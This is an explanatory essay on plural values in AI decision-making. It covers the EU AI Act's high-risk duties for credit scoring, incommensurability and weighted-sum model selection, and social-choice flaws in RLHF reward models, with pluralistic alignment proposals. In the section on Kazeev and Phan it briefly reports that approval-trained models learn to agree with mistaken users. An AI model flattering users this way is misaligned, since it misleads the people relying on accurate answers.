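The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring and some uses in criminal justice. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score people's credit, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They must identify which categories of people are likely to be affected, what harm could result and how humans will oversee the system. The assessment therefore does not require a lender to check whether its model suits a particular applicant. Article 86, however, entitles an individual seriously affected by a high-risk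 system's output to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date covers uses such as credit scoring, so lenders do not yet have to carry out the rights assessment. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed, because it is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it may have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. For now, an applicant refused by a bank's software has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which lets her ask for an explanation and a human review but does not oblige the bank to include rent in its model.

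## Several values that one score cannot rank

The bank would approve the loan applicant if it counted her rent payments. But it might have to read applicants' account statements to find those payments, and the statements also show what they buy and whom they pay. Applicants would then give up some privacy for more accurate lending. To train a model on one objective, the bank's engineers must decide how much privacy an avoided mistake is worth, and there may be no single right answer.

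### Plural values and missing comparisons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, with monism, the view that every value reduces to a single "supervalue". A utilitarian who cares only about happiness is a monist, and thinks privacy matters only because losing it makes people less happy. A pluralist might think it is bad for a bank to read someone's statements needlessly even if she never finds out. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams defended pluralism by pointing out that someone can make the right choice and still reasonably regret what she gave up. Her regret would be strange if the better option just contained more of the same thing.

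Pluralism leaves open whether we can compare the values. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and points out that we may still be able to rank options without such a unit. For example, someone could be sure that preventing 50 wrongful refusals justifies reading one person's statements, without thinking that a refusal is any particular number of times as bad as reading them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word for a more troublesome case, in which neither option is better and they are not equally good either.

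Someone who thinks two models are incommensurable believes that there is no right rate of exchange between privacy and mistakes. Someone who is only unsure about the weights believes that there is one, and that learning it would tell her which model to choose.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for incommensurability comes from an example by Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. In the general form that Ruth Chang gave it, the argument runs as follows:

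1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers are not equally good, because anything better than one of them would then be better than the other.

We can test this on the bank, using invented figures for every 1,000 applicants.

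| Model | Wrongful refusals | Applicants whose statements the bank reads |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 80 | 600 |
| Improved detailed | 80 | 570 |
| Private | 110 | 0 |

Suppose one wrongful refusal is as bad as reading $r$ people's statements. The detailed model prevents 30 refusals but requires reading 600 people's statements, so it is better than the private model if $30r > 600$, or $r > 20$. The improved version spares 30 of those people, so it is better than the private model if $r > 19$. If the detailed and private models were exactly equally good, $r$ would be 20, and this improvement would be enough to settle the choice. But someone torn between the two models would probably still be torn after the improvement.

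A range of rates might fit her values better than a single one. If every rate from 10 to 40 seems acceptable to her, she could call one model better only when it is better at all of them. She would then choose the detailed model if it prevented 70 refusals, and the private one if the detailed model prevented only 10. If the detailed model prevented between 15 and 60 refusals, she would have no ranking of the two.

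One objection is that one of the models is better and she doesn't know which. This is more plausible for the bank than for the two careers, because the bank could find out how much applicants dislike having their statements read and how much a refusal harms them. Another objection is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, meaning that it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing them. The third step would be rejected by a utilitarian, who would convert refusals and intrusions into welfare and choose whichever model had the higher total.

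Further research could narrow the range by showing how much distress and hardship each model causes, but it could not show how bad an intrusion is if the person never learns of it. Someone who thinks such an intrusion matters would still have to judge how much it matters, and the argument is most convincing to her. Vagueness and parity are different theories, but both give the bank a reason to doubt that more data will produce one correct rate.

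### Weighted sums and a model they cannot select

When several values matter, engineers usually score each model on every value and take a weighted sum of the scores. The weights set a constant rate of exchange between the values. A pluralist could use these weights as a convenient convention, much as Aristotle, according to Chang, suggested that money might measure different goods well enough for practical purposes.

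A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated model. When the values are the two groups' error rates, it can therefore select A, B or C but not D. Suppose the engineers find another model, E, with error rates of 12% for the majority and 14.8% for the minority. No other model dominates E, since A and B are worse for the minority, C is worse for the majority, and D is worse for both.

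With a weight of $m$ on the minority's error rate and $1-m$ on the majority's, E's weighted sum is $12(1-m) + 14.8m$. This is lower than B's only if $m$ is above 0.91, and lower than C's only if $m$ is below 0.71. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a deployer who wanted a compromise between B and C could not find E by varying the weight. Similarly, no penalty could select the earlier model with error rates of 9.2% and 20%.

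One reply is that E is a poor compromise. If the deployer used B for a randomly chosen half of people and C for the rest, the error rates would be 12% and 14.5%, which is better than E for the minority and no worse for the majority. The mixture's error rates are averages of those of B and C, but other values may not average in this way. For example, if B and C needed different personal data and the deployer had to collect both sets from everyone before assigning people to a model, the mixture would be worse for privacy than either model alone.

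E is a problem for weighted sums, but some other single scores can rank it first. For example, the deployer could measure how far each group's error rate is above the lowest available (5% for the majority and 14% for the minority), multiply the minority's gap by 8, and minimise the larger of the two numbers. This gives 8 for B, 7 for E and 9 for C, and A and D do worse, so E comes first. A pluralist who rejects all single scores therefore needs a further argument.

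### Menus, thresholds and priorities

The deployer could avoid adding up the values by showing a decision-maker every undominated model, setting a minimum standard for each value, or putting the values in order of priority.

| Method | What it assumes about the values | Models selected from A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | They trade off at a constant rate | A, B or C, depending on the weights |
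| Menu of undominated models | More of one is always better if the others stay the same | A, B, C and E |
| Minimum thresholds | Gains in one cannot make up for falling below the minimum in another | B, C and E, if no group may have more than 15% errors |
| Lexical order | Any gain in the first outweighs any loss in the others | C, if the minority's error rate comes first |

A menu requires the fewest assumptions, but it may not narrow the choice much. Here it removes only D, and D would return to the menu if the deployer also valued privacy and D used the least personal data.

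Improving a model on one value without making it worse on any other may not make it better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chang's view that values can form "organic unities", in which the balance between them also matters. For example, adding pleasure to a life might make it worse overall by making it unbalanced. Similarly, someone might think that reducing only the majority's errors makes a model worse, because it widens the gap between the groups.

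One can keep the menu by treating balance as a separate value. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) do this in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, with a definition from Annie Liang and colleagues. One model dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the groups' errors is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is lower. The menu is then the frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. Suppose another model had error rates of 13% for the majority and 10% for the minority. It would be better than C for both groups, so an opponent of levelling down would reject C. But C would stay on the frontier because its gap is zero.

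Someone still has to choose among the options. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that technical design alone cannot settle trade-offs between values in AI systems, and that institutions must decide how to set objectives and how the people affected can contest them. This is a good reason not to leave the choice to whichever engineer sets the weights, but it does not give the decision-maker a method for choosing. Applicants may also disagree about how much their privacy is worth.

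Thresholds require less of the decision-maker, who only has to say what is acceptable. They also fit a common view about rights and duties, which is that enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Chang calls this discontinuity. Thresholds don't settle which model to choose when several are acceptable. Some philosophers, known as satisficers, think choosing any good enough option can be justified even when a better one is available. As with limits on error rates, where the thresholds are set can decide the outcome. If the bank allows at most 100 wrongful refusals and 650 people's statements, only the two detailed models qualify, but if it allows 120 refusals and 500 statements, only the private one does.

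A lexical order is the most demanding. It rejects any constant rate of exchange between values, but it still ranks every pair of models that differ on any of them, so it leaves no room for incommensurability. If privacy came first, the bank would have to refuse hundreds of reliable applicants to avoid reading one person's statements. Chang's example of an emergency doctor makes such priorities hard to accept even for human life. The doctor could save lives for 20 hours a day, but may work for 16 and spend some of the remaining time on good meals without misjudging the value of life.

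### The cost of leaving the weights open

In practice, engineers have to estimate the frontier from a sample. Fallah and colleagues study linear models that predict a number for people in two groups, with one formula for both. Under squared loss and with at least two features, the pairs of group errors that these models can achieve form a convex shape, meaning one with no dents, so there is no model like E that weighted sums would miss. If each group's best model also predicts at least as well for that group as for the other, varying the weight traces the whole frontier.

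If a deployer chooses the weight before training, the expected increase in the weighted total caused by limited data is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, so four times as much data cuts it to about a quarter. Fallah and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for all weights at once, which lets a deployer look at every fitted model before choosing, though four times as much data only halves this bound.

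The two results differ because they measure different things. The bound for all weights concerns each group's error separately, while the other result concerns the weighted total. In that total, a small gain for one group largely cancels a small loss for the other, so the total is easier to get right. Each group's error varies at the slower rate even when the weight is fixed, so the difference does not come from leaving the weight undecided.

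A deployer that has not decided how to weigh two groups against each other needs more data. If it cared about only one group, it would need no data on the other, but if it wants the whole frontier, it needs enough data on both. With 15 normally distributed features and about 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 90 people from each group. Even then, the bound depends on facts about the population that a deployer would rarely know.

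The weight also determines whom to sample. Suppose the groups' features vary in the same way, their outcomes are equally hard to predict, and the deployer already knows how the features vary. The best split of the sample then matches the weights, so a deployer giving one group a weight of 0.9 should take 900 of its 1,000 cases from that group. If it later decides to weight the groups equally, its loss from limited data will be about 2.8 times what it would have been with 500 cases from each. Choosing the weight after sampling does less harm if the deployer must also estimate how the features vary and the right predictions differ greatly between the groups, because roughly equal samples are then best for most weights.

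The deployer may also get a different trade-off from the one it picked. In simulations on synthetic data, Fallah and colleagues found that the fitted models behaved as if small weights on a group had been larger than intended and large weights smaller. A decision-maker choosing among estimated trade-offs should therefore see how uncertain each group's error is.

### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

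Some critics object to any single objective, however carefully chosen. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Peter Eckersley among those who have questioned whether a reward or utility function can represent human preferences well. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Eckersley bases his case on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

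Derek Parfit devised the best-known problem of this kind. Imagine three worlds:

- World 1 has a million people with a welfare of 100 each.
- World 2 has the same people at 101, plus another million at 10, whose lives are still worth living.
- World 3 has two million people at 60 each.

World 2 seems better than World 1, because the original people gain and the others have lives worth living. World 3 seems better than World 2, because it has more total welfare, shared equally. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Most people would say World 1 is better than a world with that population.

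These judgements form a circle, so no set of scores can fit them all. Maximising total welfare means accepting the vast population. Maximising average welfare means rejecting the first step, since the average falls from 100 to 55.5. Philosophers have proved more general theorems with the same structure. Learning the objective from people's judgements doesn't help if those judgements form a circle.

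Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He considers two alternatives. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. It must leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would imply its answer. The second assigns probabilities to several complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the $n$ judgements in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being violated.

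The theorems show that we cannot keep all these judgements, but a utilitarian can answer that one of them is false. A partial order does not keep them all either, since it omits at least two. The argument is less relevant to lending and diagnosis than to decisions that affect who will exist, such as population policy. Models A to E all serve the same thousand people, so choosing between them does not create this circle. The problem also does not depend on value pluralism, because welfare is the only value in the example.

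### Whether consistent choices imply a single score

Defenders of a single objective can reply that the bank has to use some model, and that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if she were maximising one score. A single choice cannot show this, because any choice maximises a score that gives 1 to the chosen model and 0 to the rest. A stronger version of the reply relies on results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem assumes completeness, which means that, given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who finds the detailed and private models incommensurable rejects this assumption, so the theorem cannot show that she is wrong.

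She can still have a reason for her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Amartya Sen's distinction between optimising, or choosing something at least as good as every alternative, and maximising, or choosing something that is not worse than any alternative. If the bank's best two models are incommensurable, it cannot optimise, but it can maximise by using either one.

If the bank chooses more than once, it can end up with a worse model than it started with. Suppose it starts with the improved detailed model, switches to the private one, and then switches to the original detailed model. Each switch is between incommensurable models, so each seems permissible. Yet the bank ends up reading 30 more people's statements than it did at the start, without preventing any more refusals. No single score fits these choices, because the private model would have to score at least as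 high as the improved detailed one, and the original detailed model at least as high as the private one, although the original is worse than its improved version.

John Broome suggests a way to avoid such losses without ranking every option in advance. Choosing a career in law over one in music also means choosing it over worse careers in music. Likewise, if the bank chooses the private model over the improved detailed model, it has also rejected the original detailed model. Broome allows people to change their minds later as long as they disown their earlier choice. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can create a reason to stick with one by committing to it.

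If the bank follows Broome's suggestion, an observer could describe its choice as maximising a score with $r$ below 19. If it keeps the improved detailed model instead, the observer would infer a rate of 19 or more. Both choices are permissible, so the bank could not use such a score to decide between them.

Incomplete values can also guide choices under uncertainty. Caspar Hare asks us to compare two gambles on options that are on a par. Suppose the bank must choose between two gambles on the same coin. The first gives it a slightly improved detailed model on heads and a slightly improved private model on tails. The second gives it the original private model on heads and the original detailed model on tails. Hare thinks the bank should choose the first gamble, which guarantees an improved model, even though neither result of the coin favours that gamble. The range of rates supports Hare,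 because the first gamble is better on average at every rate from 10 to 40, so the bank does not need to settle on a single rate.

The case for a single rate is stronger when an organisation makes many decisions. Suppose the bank uses the private model for car loans instead of the improved detailed one, so it wrongly refuses 30 more applicants but reads 570 fewer people's statements. For mortgages, it makes the opposite choice and reads 600 people's statements to prevent 20 wrongful refusals. The range from 10 to 40 permits each choice, but reversing both would lead to 10 fewer wrongful refusals and 30 fewer people having their statements read. If the bank cares only about its totals, it should therefore apply the same rate to both products, although this argument does not determine which rate. The car-loan applicants could object that the reversal takes away their privacy to improve the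 bank's overall figures.

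## Training on the judgements of people who disagree

Engineers can't look up whether a joke is offensive or which of two answers is more helpful, the way a bank can look up whether a past borrower repaid, so they ask people, called annotators, to judge. Annotators often disagree. An engineer who wants one label or score for each item has to combine their judgements, and the method determines how much each person's view counts.

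### From many labels to one

Suppose ten annotators rate how abusive a comment is from 1 to 5. Six give it a 1 and four give it a 5. Engineers often keep only the majority's label, so the model learns the same thing as if all ten had agreed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as one of many collective decisions in machine learning that developers usually make implicitly or not at all.

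If the engineers keep all ten ratings, the loss function determines how the ratings are combined. As with the hospital stays, the best single prediction depends on the loss. Under zero-one or absolute loss it is 1, and under squared loss it is 2.6, a rating that nobody chose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for aggregating preferences.

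Combining judgements makes sense when there is a fact to find. If ten radiologists disagree about whether a bone is broken, some of them are wrong, and pooling their opinions may cancel out the mistakes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual statistical methods suit cases like this, but that people can disagree about how an AI system should behave because they have different values. The four annotators who found the comment abusive may not have made a mistake.

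Average ratings partly reflect how strongly people feel, but only if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Someone who gives only 1s and 5s has more influence on the ranking than someone with equally strong opinions who gives 2s and 4s.

### Reward models and the Borda count

Developers of language models often ask for comparisons instead, which avoids the problem of scales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that someone prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

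$$\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Equal scores mean that an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either response, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one. The engineers choose the scores that minimise the log loss on the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

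All this assumes that everybody's choices come from the same set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when they don't, the fitted scores rank responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to ranking each response by how often it wins, averaged over its opponents.

The reason is easy to see from the slope of the loss. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of people who choose $i$ over $j$, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. At the lowest loss, every response satisfies

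$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the response's predicted win rates, and the right-hand side is the sum of its actual win rates. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it also has a higher actual total. The result assumes that the reward model can give each response any score.

### An example where Borda and the sum of utilities disagree

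Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and everyone always chooses the one they value more.

| Response | Value to 60% of people | Value to the other 40% | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | (60% + 60%)/2 = 60% |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | (40% + 100%)/2 = 70% |
| c | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | (40% + 0%)/2 = 20% |

A majority prefers a to each of the other responses, and a has the highest total value. But b has the highest average win rate, so the reward model ranks it first. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c, which implies that 58% of people prefer b to a, although only 40% do. A language model that always gave b would provide half the average value of one that always gave a.

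This happens because c is included. If annotators compared only a and b, a would win by 60% to 40%, but everyone prefers b to c, which raises b's average win rate. The 60% who prefer a to b could change the result by lying. If they all claimed to prefer c to b, a would come first with an average win rate of 60%, followed by c with 50% and b with 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport, which is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

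The example depends on people choosing very consistently. If they sometimes choose the response they value less, and do so more often when the difference in value is small, their choices reveal something about how strongly they feel. If they chose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the values in the table, a would come first. For b to come first, people would have to pick the better of two responses about 87% of the time when the responses differ in value by 0.1.

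No rule for consistent choices can fully solve this problem, because the comparisons do not record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the 60% valued a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 40% at 0, 1 and 0.9. Everyone would make the same choices as before, but the average values would be 0.6, 0.94 and 0.36, so b would now be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. They also show that standard training does recover it if, roughly, people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response.

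That condition fails in their example of a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the customers' choices teaches the assistant to leave out this information, even though a few students badly need it.

Preference training is not straightforwardly utilitarian, because it minimises the average loss over comparisons rather than maximising the average welfare of the people who made them, so Harsanyi's theorem would not justify the result. The annotators may also be unlike the people who use the model, and what they choose may not be good for them.

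### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

Ge and colleagues judged the method by two conditions from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model must rank the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must produce that ranking. The method violates the second condition in the example above, because the majorities favour a over b over c but the fitted scores put b first.

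The Borda count respects unanimous preferences, but real reward models can't give each response an arbitrary score, because they compute scores from the response's features. Ge and colleagues studied linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any other convex loss that meets some mild conditions, can violate both requirements.

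In the next example, which extends one of theirs, 60% of people give the two features weights of 1 and 2, while the other 40% give them −3 and 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2, 1 | 4 | −5 | 0.5 |
| e | 1, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.3 |
| f | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | −0.001, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.0001 |

If everyone again chooses consistently, the fitted weights are about 0.2 and 0.1. Everyone prefers g to f, but the model ranks f higher. The features of f and g are so similar that their scores are nearly equal whatever the weights, so this pair has almost no influence on the fit. Disagreements about the other pairs determine the weights, which happen to put f and g in the wrong order.

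Nobody would lose much from this particular mistake. The theorem proves that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common or serious in practice. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model will preserve even unanimous preferences.

Ge and colleagues also tried using only the majority's choice for each pair. This satisfied majority consistency, but they proved that any linear rule based only on majorities sometimes violates Pareto optimality. They then designed a rule called "leximax Copeland subject to PO" that meets both conditions. It builds on the Copeland score, the number of other responses that a response beats in majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

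Sometimes no single ranking agrees with every majority preference. If a third of people prefer x to y to z, a third y to z to x, and a third z to x to y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. No set of scores can fit all three results. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that giving a reward model more detailed features can expose more cycles like this one, because the model then separates responses it had treated as identical. In the paper's experiments, a moderately detailed set of features often fitted the pooled choices best.

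### How much average utility is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how badly a training method can do by utilitarian standards. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. In the example with a, b and c, the ratio was 0.92/0.46, or 2.

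They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone chooses response $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\beta = 5$, people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The table gives the distortion for large $\beta$ and unlimited data.

| Method | If the model can change freely | If it must stay close to the original model |
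|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | At least about $\beta$, at most a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without any limit |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

The last row means that some loss is unavoidable. At $\beta = 5$, every method has some population for which the best model would provide about 2.5 times as much average utility as the one the method produces. The loss grows as people's choices become more reliable, because a person who never makes a mistake reveals only which response she prefers, not by how much.

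Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in a head-to-head vote. In the first example it would always give a, which is the best choice for the original values. If people had the other set of values, it would still give a, which would average 0.6, although b would average 0.94.

Standard RLHF does especially badly when the model must stay close to the original. This is probably because the model can then only shift gradually towards responses with higher scores, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Developers limit how far the model can move, so the right-hand column is more realistic. But distortion is calculated for the worst possible population, so a method with a poor guarantee may do well with real people. Comparing methods by distortion also assumes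 that average utility is the right goal and that one person's scale from 0 to 1 is comparable with another's.

### Four remedies and the values behind them

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, also aim for average utility. They show that people with firm preferences count for less in standard training. Under certain assumptions about the data, the fitted weights are an average of people's own weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of her choices. For someone who picks one response in a pair with probability $q$, that variance is $q(1-q)$. It is 0.25 for a person who is evenly torn and about 0.01 for one who is 99% sure, so the torn person counts about 25 times as much on that pair.

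Their remedy is to replace the log loss with the zero-one loss, which only counts how many choices the scores predict wrongly. The scores then follow the majority on each pair whenever a consistent ranking allows it. Aouad and colleagues prove that the resulting ranking matches average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. When they tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without assuming symmetry, the share of pairs on which the scores disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%.

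This improvement is easy to implement, since it changes only the loss function, but it cannot help a minority with much more at stake. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Standard training picks the majority's option, although the minority's has the higher average utility. With only two options, the sign estimator would also pick the majority's, because the utilities in this example are not symmetric.

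Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, in which the reward model learns a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful response for 25% of "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving. When one version of their model ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their range, the figure fell to 13%, with only a slight loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way penalises responses that some people strongly dislike, even if most people like them.

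Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply a worst-group objective to language models. They sort annotators into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model for each group, and train the language model to raise the reward for the group where it is lowest. They tested the method on language models of up to seven billion parameters. According to *MPO* (2025), training several reward models takes a lot of computation, and balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. *MPO* proposes an alternative that needs less computation.

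The groups' rewards are also hard to compare. The Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores does not affect the fit, but it can change which group counts as worst off. If we use the values in the first example as scores, the lowest reward is 0.8 under a, 0.1 under b and 0 under c, so max-min training selects a. If we subtract 1 from all of the minority's scores, the lowest rewards become −0.2, 0 and −0.1, so max-min training selects b. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as being equally well off, because the comparison data do not determine it.

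Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculate what a trained model does to each participant. They assume that person $n$ values features of the outcome with weights $\theta_n$. A model's impact $\psi$ lists how much of each feature its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. The person's welfare is then

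$$U_n = \theta_n^{\top}\psi$$

They find that standard RLHF has the same effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and giving the answer she would choose, provided the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. This differs from the Borda result because the model chooses each option with the probability its scores imply, instead of always giving the top-scoring response. A group that supplies 5% of the annotators therefore decides about 5% of the answers, however much is at stake for it.

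With the problem in this form, a developer can maximise average welfare under the side constraint that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen floor. The solution is the same as that of maximising a weighted average which gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. If the developer sets the floor as high as possible for everyone, the result is max-min training for individuals.

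Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, both standard RLHF and maximising average welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, mainly because of a few people whose floors were hard to meet. The calculations depend on a fixed set of features that represent what people care about, with 15 for the chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors has a lot of power, and leave open who that should be. They add that developers already exercise this power when they choose which annotators to hire.

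### Giving up on one answer for everyone

All these methods are designed to resolve disagreement and produce one model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways for a model to preserve disagreement. The question of whether to move an elderly parent into a care home can illustrate all three.

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
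- A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a particular religion.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would, so if 60% favour the care home, so do 60% of its responses.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that standard RLHF already does something close to the last of these, with annotators as the population. That approach suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but someone asking for advice about her mother would get one opinion drawn at random. The Overton approach would serve her better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer this way, whereas earlier work combined several models that each represented one community. Somebody must still decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. Steering leaves that choice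 to the user, who may only want to hear her own opinion repeated. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both personalisation and adapting models to particular cultures as kinds of steering.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Some professions already work this way. A pharmacist's duties aren't set by averaging her customers' preferences, and she can rightly refuse to give a customer antibiotics for a cold.

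This explains why some preferences should carry no weight in some roles, something none of the voting rules can explain. It also permits different standards for a tutor and a general assistant. But negotiation has its own aggregation problem, because the parties may not agree, and those with more power may get better terms.

### A floor beneath the disagreement

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment at the ICML machine learning conference, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that negotiators with bad values could agree on bad standards. They argue that developers should commit to non-negotiable minimum standards before considering how to represent different views. They say a model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law.

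They welcome pluralism as long as a model meets the minimum standards. A model should adapt its language and assumptions to the user, and its advice should reflect real differences in values, such as how much a culture expects families to care for elderly parents. But it should not help a user pay a bribe just because bribes are normal where they live.

Part of Kazeev and Phan's case is that people, in the moment, reward things they say they don't want. Models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are mistaken, even though people say they want accurate answers. The other part is that many people hold views that AI companies publicly reject. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be raised properly. Sorensen and colleagues also accept that some views should be out of bounds, but Kazeev and Phan think such limits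 should come first and be stated openly.

The obvious objection is that someone has to set the floor, and this one reflects a particular Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they give comes from within a tradition. They reply that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and the rule of law by whether officials apply rules predictably. They also want developers to publish the floor, with reasons, so that the people it affects can challenge it.

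The reply works well for accuracy, since a vote can't change whether a vaccine is safe. It works less well for the moral cases that make the floor seem necessary. By Kazeev and Phan's own account, hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so respect for the law would not stop a model from explaining how to do it. A competent model could warn parents about the harm to children's development, but Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure success, and a parent's goal might be obedience. The floor would rule out the advice only if it included a judgement that a child's interests limit what a parent may ask for. Many of the people the model serves would reject that judgement, and no external benchmark would show that they were wrong.
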